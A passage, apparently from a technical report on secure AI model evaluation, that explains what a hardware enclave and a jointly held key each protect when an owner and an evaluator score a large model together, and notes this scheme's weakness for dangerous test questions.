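The enclave handles the weights, the questions, the model's intermediate values and its answers in plaintext, so only the hardware protects them. Someone who broke into the enclave could read them all, even if the joint key remained secure. The joint key protects the answer key, the marks on individual questions and the total until both parties agree to release it. If another model marks written answers against a rubric inside the enclave, the rubric also depends on the hardware for protection.

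This is the only one of the three evaluations that organisations can practically run now on a large model. It suits an owner and an evaluator who already accept using an enclave but want joint control over the score. It adds little protection for dangerous questions, because anyone who got them out of the enclave could do harm without the answer key.
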